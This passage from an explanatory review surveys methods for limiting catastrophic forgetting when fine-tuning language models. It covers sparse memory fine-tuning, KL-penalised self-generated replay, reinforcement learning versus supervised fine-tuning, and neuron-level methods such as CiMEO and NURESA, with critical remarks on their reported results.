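Another way to limit forgetting is to change only a few weights for each batch of training examples. Sparse memory fine-tuning adds a large table of memory rows to the model, which reads only a few of them for each input. Training updates the rows that the model reads most heavily for the current batch. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), models trained this way learned new facts at least as well as models trained with LoRA or ordinary fine-tuning, and they forgot much less on tests of general questions and mathematics.

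Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, repeated the idea with a model of half a billion parameters. The model gained 2.5 points on medical exam questions, and two measures of its older abilities stayed within about a point of their original values. LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning gained more on the medical questions but clearly changed both measures. This result looks more like a trade-off than the 2025 result did. Sparse memory fine-tuning also shows that growth and selective training can work together, because the memory table is an addition to the model.

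### Replaying the model's own text

The self-generated replay that Marek and colleagues tested needs no added units. It adds a penalty for changed predictions to the error on the new task:

total error = error on new data + λ × KL(old predictions, new predictions)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. For each possible next token, it multiplies the old probability by the logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one, then adds up the results. If the model used to give two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and now gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

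A chat model normally answers questions, so it is less obvious how to sample its knowledge broadly. Marek and colleagues gave a Llama chat model with about a billion parameters only the marker that begins a text. It produced passages resembling its original training data, including the start of a medical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and some computer code.

During training on Verilog, the penalty protected this model's science and general knowledge scores equally well whether it used the model's own text or another model's training data. Ordinary next-token training on the other model's data made forgetting worse, possibly because that text was also unfamiliar.

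Replay takes more computation during training, since both the original model and the new one process the replay text, but doubling the blocks adds computation every time someone uses the model. Replay could therefore take less computation overall for a widely used model.

### Learning from the model's own answers

The training method can also affect how much a model of fixed size forgets. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers from an outside source. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

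Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They trained dozens of versions of a model with three billion parameters, then tested their older abilities on six benchmarks, including MMLU, WinoGrande and a programming test. At equal scores on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less. On mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in benchmark scores.

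Forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones, again measured by the divergence. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models.

The image experiment shows why supervised training and reinforcement learning differ. The network had to label each image of a digit with any digit of the same parity, so every even label was correct for an even image. Suppose it originally gives an image of a 4 a probability of 0.4 for the label 4, 0.1 for the label 2 and 0.5 for odd labels. Changing the probabilities of the two even labels to 0.8 and 0.2 solves the task and keeps their ratio. Supervised training that uses 2 as the label for every even image also solves it, but requires a much larger change. Reinforcement learning tends towards the smaller change because it trains on answers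 the model already gives.

Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this by calculating which correct labels required the least change. A model trained on those labels with supervised learning forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Another group had attributed reinforcement learning's advantage to its use of wrong answers as negative examples, but the advantage remained when Shenfeld and colleagues removed them.

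Reinforcement learning provides less training signal if the model never finds a correct answer, as may happen with new facts or an unfamiliar language. Added units could be more useful in those cases. The results also suggest that a better test of growth would compare growing and fixed-size models whose answers on the new task have moved equally far from the original model's.

### Neuron-level methods in 2026

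Several methods from the second half of 2026 train selected existing units or weights instead of adding new ones. *NeuPAT* (2026) does this for language models that learn to process images. It measures how strongly each unit responds to text and to images, then uses these measurements to protect language ability without replay.

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models*, divided instructions into six kinds of thinking, such as remembering, analysing and creating. For each kind, their method, CiMEO, finds the weights with the largest error gradients and updates only those. They trained a Qwen3 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1.4 million instructions:

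| Method | Average of five tests | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.9% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.2% | 39.3% |
| LoRA | 27.8% | 68.1% |
| CiMEO | 38.9% | 67.6% |
| Same method, random weights | 26.0% | 67.6% |

CiMEO had the highest average, just ahead of a LoRA variant at 38.2%. But its lead over standard LoRA came from two tests, Chinese programming problems and the multiple-choice test CMMLU. On CMMLU, the original model and LoRA both scored 0.02%, far below chance, so CiMEO may mainly have learned to answer in the right format.

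The mathematics column shows forgetting more clearly. LoRA and randomly chosen weights preserved the old score as well as CiMEO did, which suggests that finding the right weights helped with new learning more than with retention. The figures for ordinary fine-tuning need checking, because the published table lists the same scores on all five tests for PiSSA, a different method.

*Neurons Are All You Need* (Alzagatiti, Glanzman and colleagues, 2026) describes NURESA, a method for transferring learning from one model to another. NURESA gives each unit a register that records its activity during fine-tuning. It then transfers the learned settings of selected units into a fresh copy of the original model, which needs no further training. With half of the units selected, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 88% of the fine-tuned model's score on school mathematics problems. It also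 kept its score on a harder mathematics test, on which the fine-tuned model had lost about nine points.

This is a partial transfer of fine-tuning, so the model learned less and forgot less. Alzagatiti and colleagues did not compare it with a model fine-tuned only until it reached the same score on the school problems. That model might also have kept its skill at harder mathematics. Other researchers can't easily repeat the work yet, because the code and full procedures are available only on request.

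### Use by developers

Some released language models, including LLaMA Pro and SOLAR, gained layers after their first training. SOLAR's developers duplicated layers in 2023, then continued pretraining to recover the performance lost in the process. Their goal was a stronger model, and they did not freeze the old layers to protect earlier skills.

No leading developer has publicly said that it adds units to its main models to prevent forgetting. Google researchers helped write both the Lifelong-MoE and *Grow, Don't Overwrite* papers, but neither paper reports using its method in a product. Developers publish few details of how they update their largest models, so they may be adding units without saying so.
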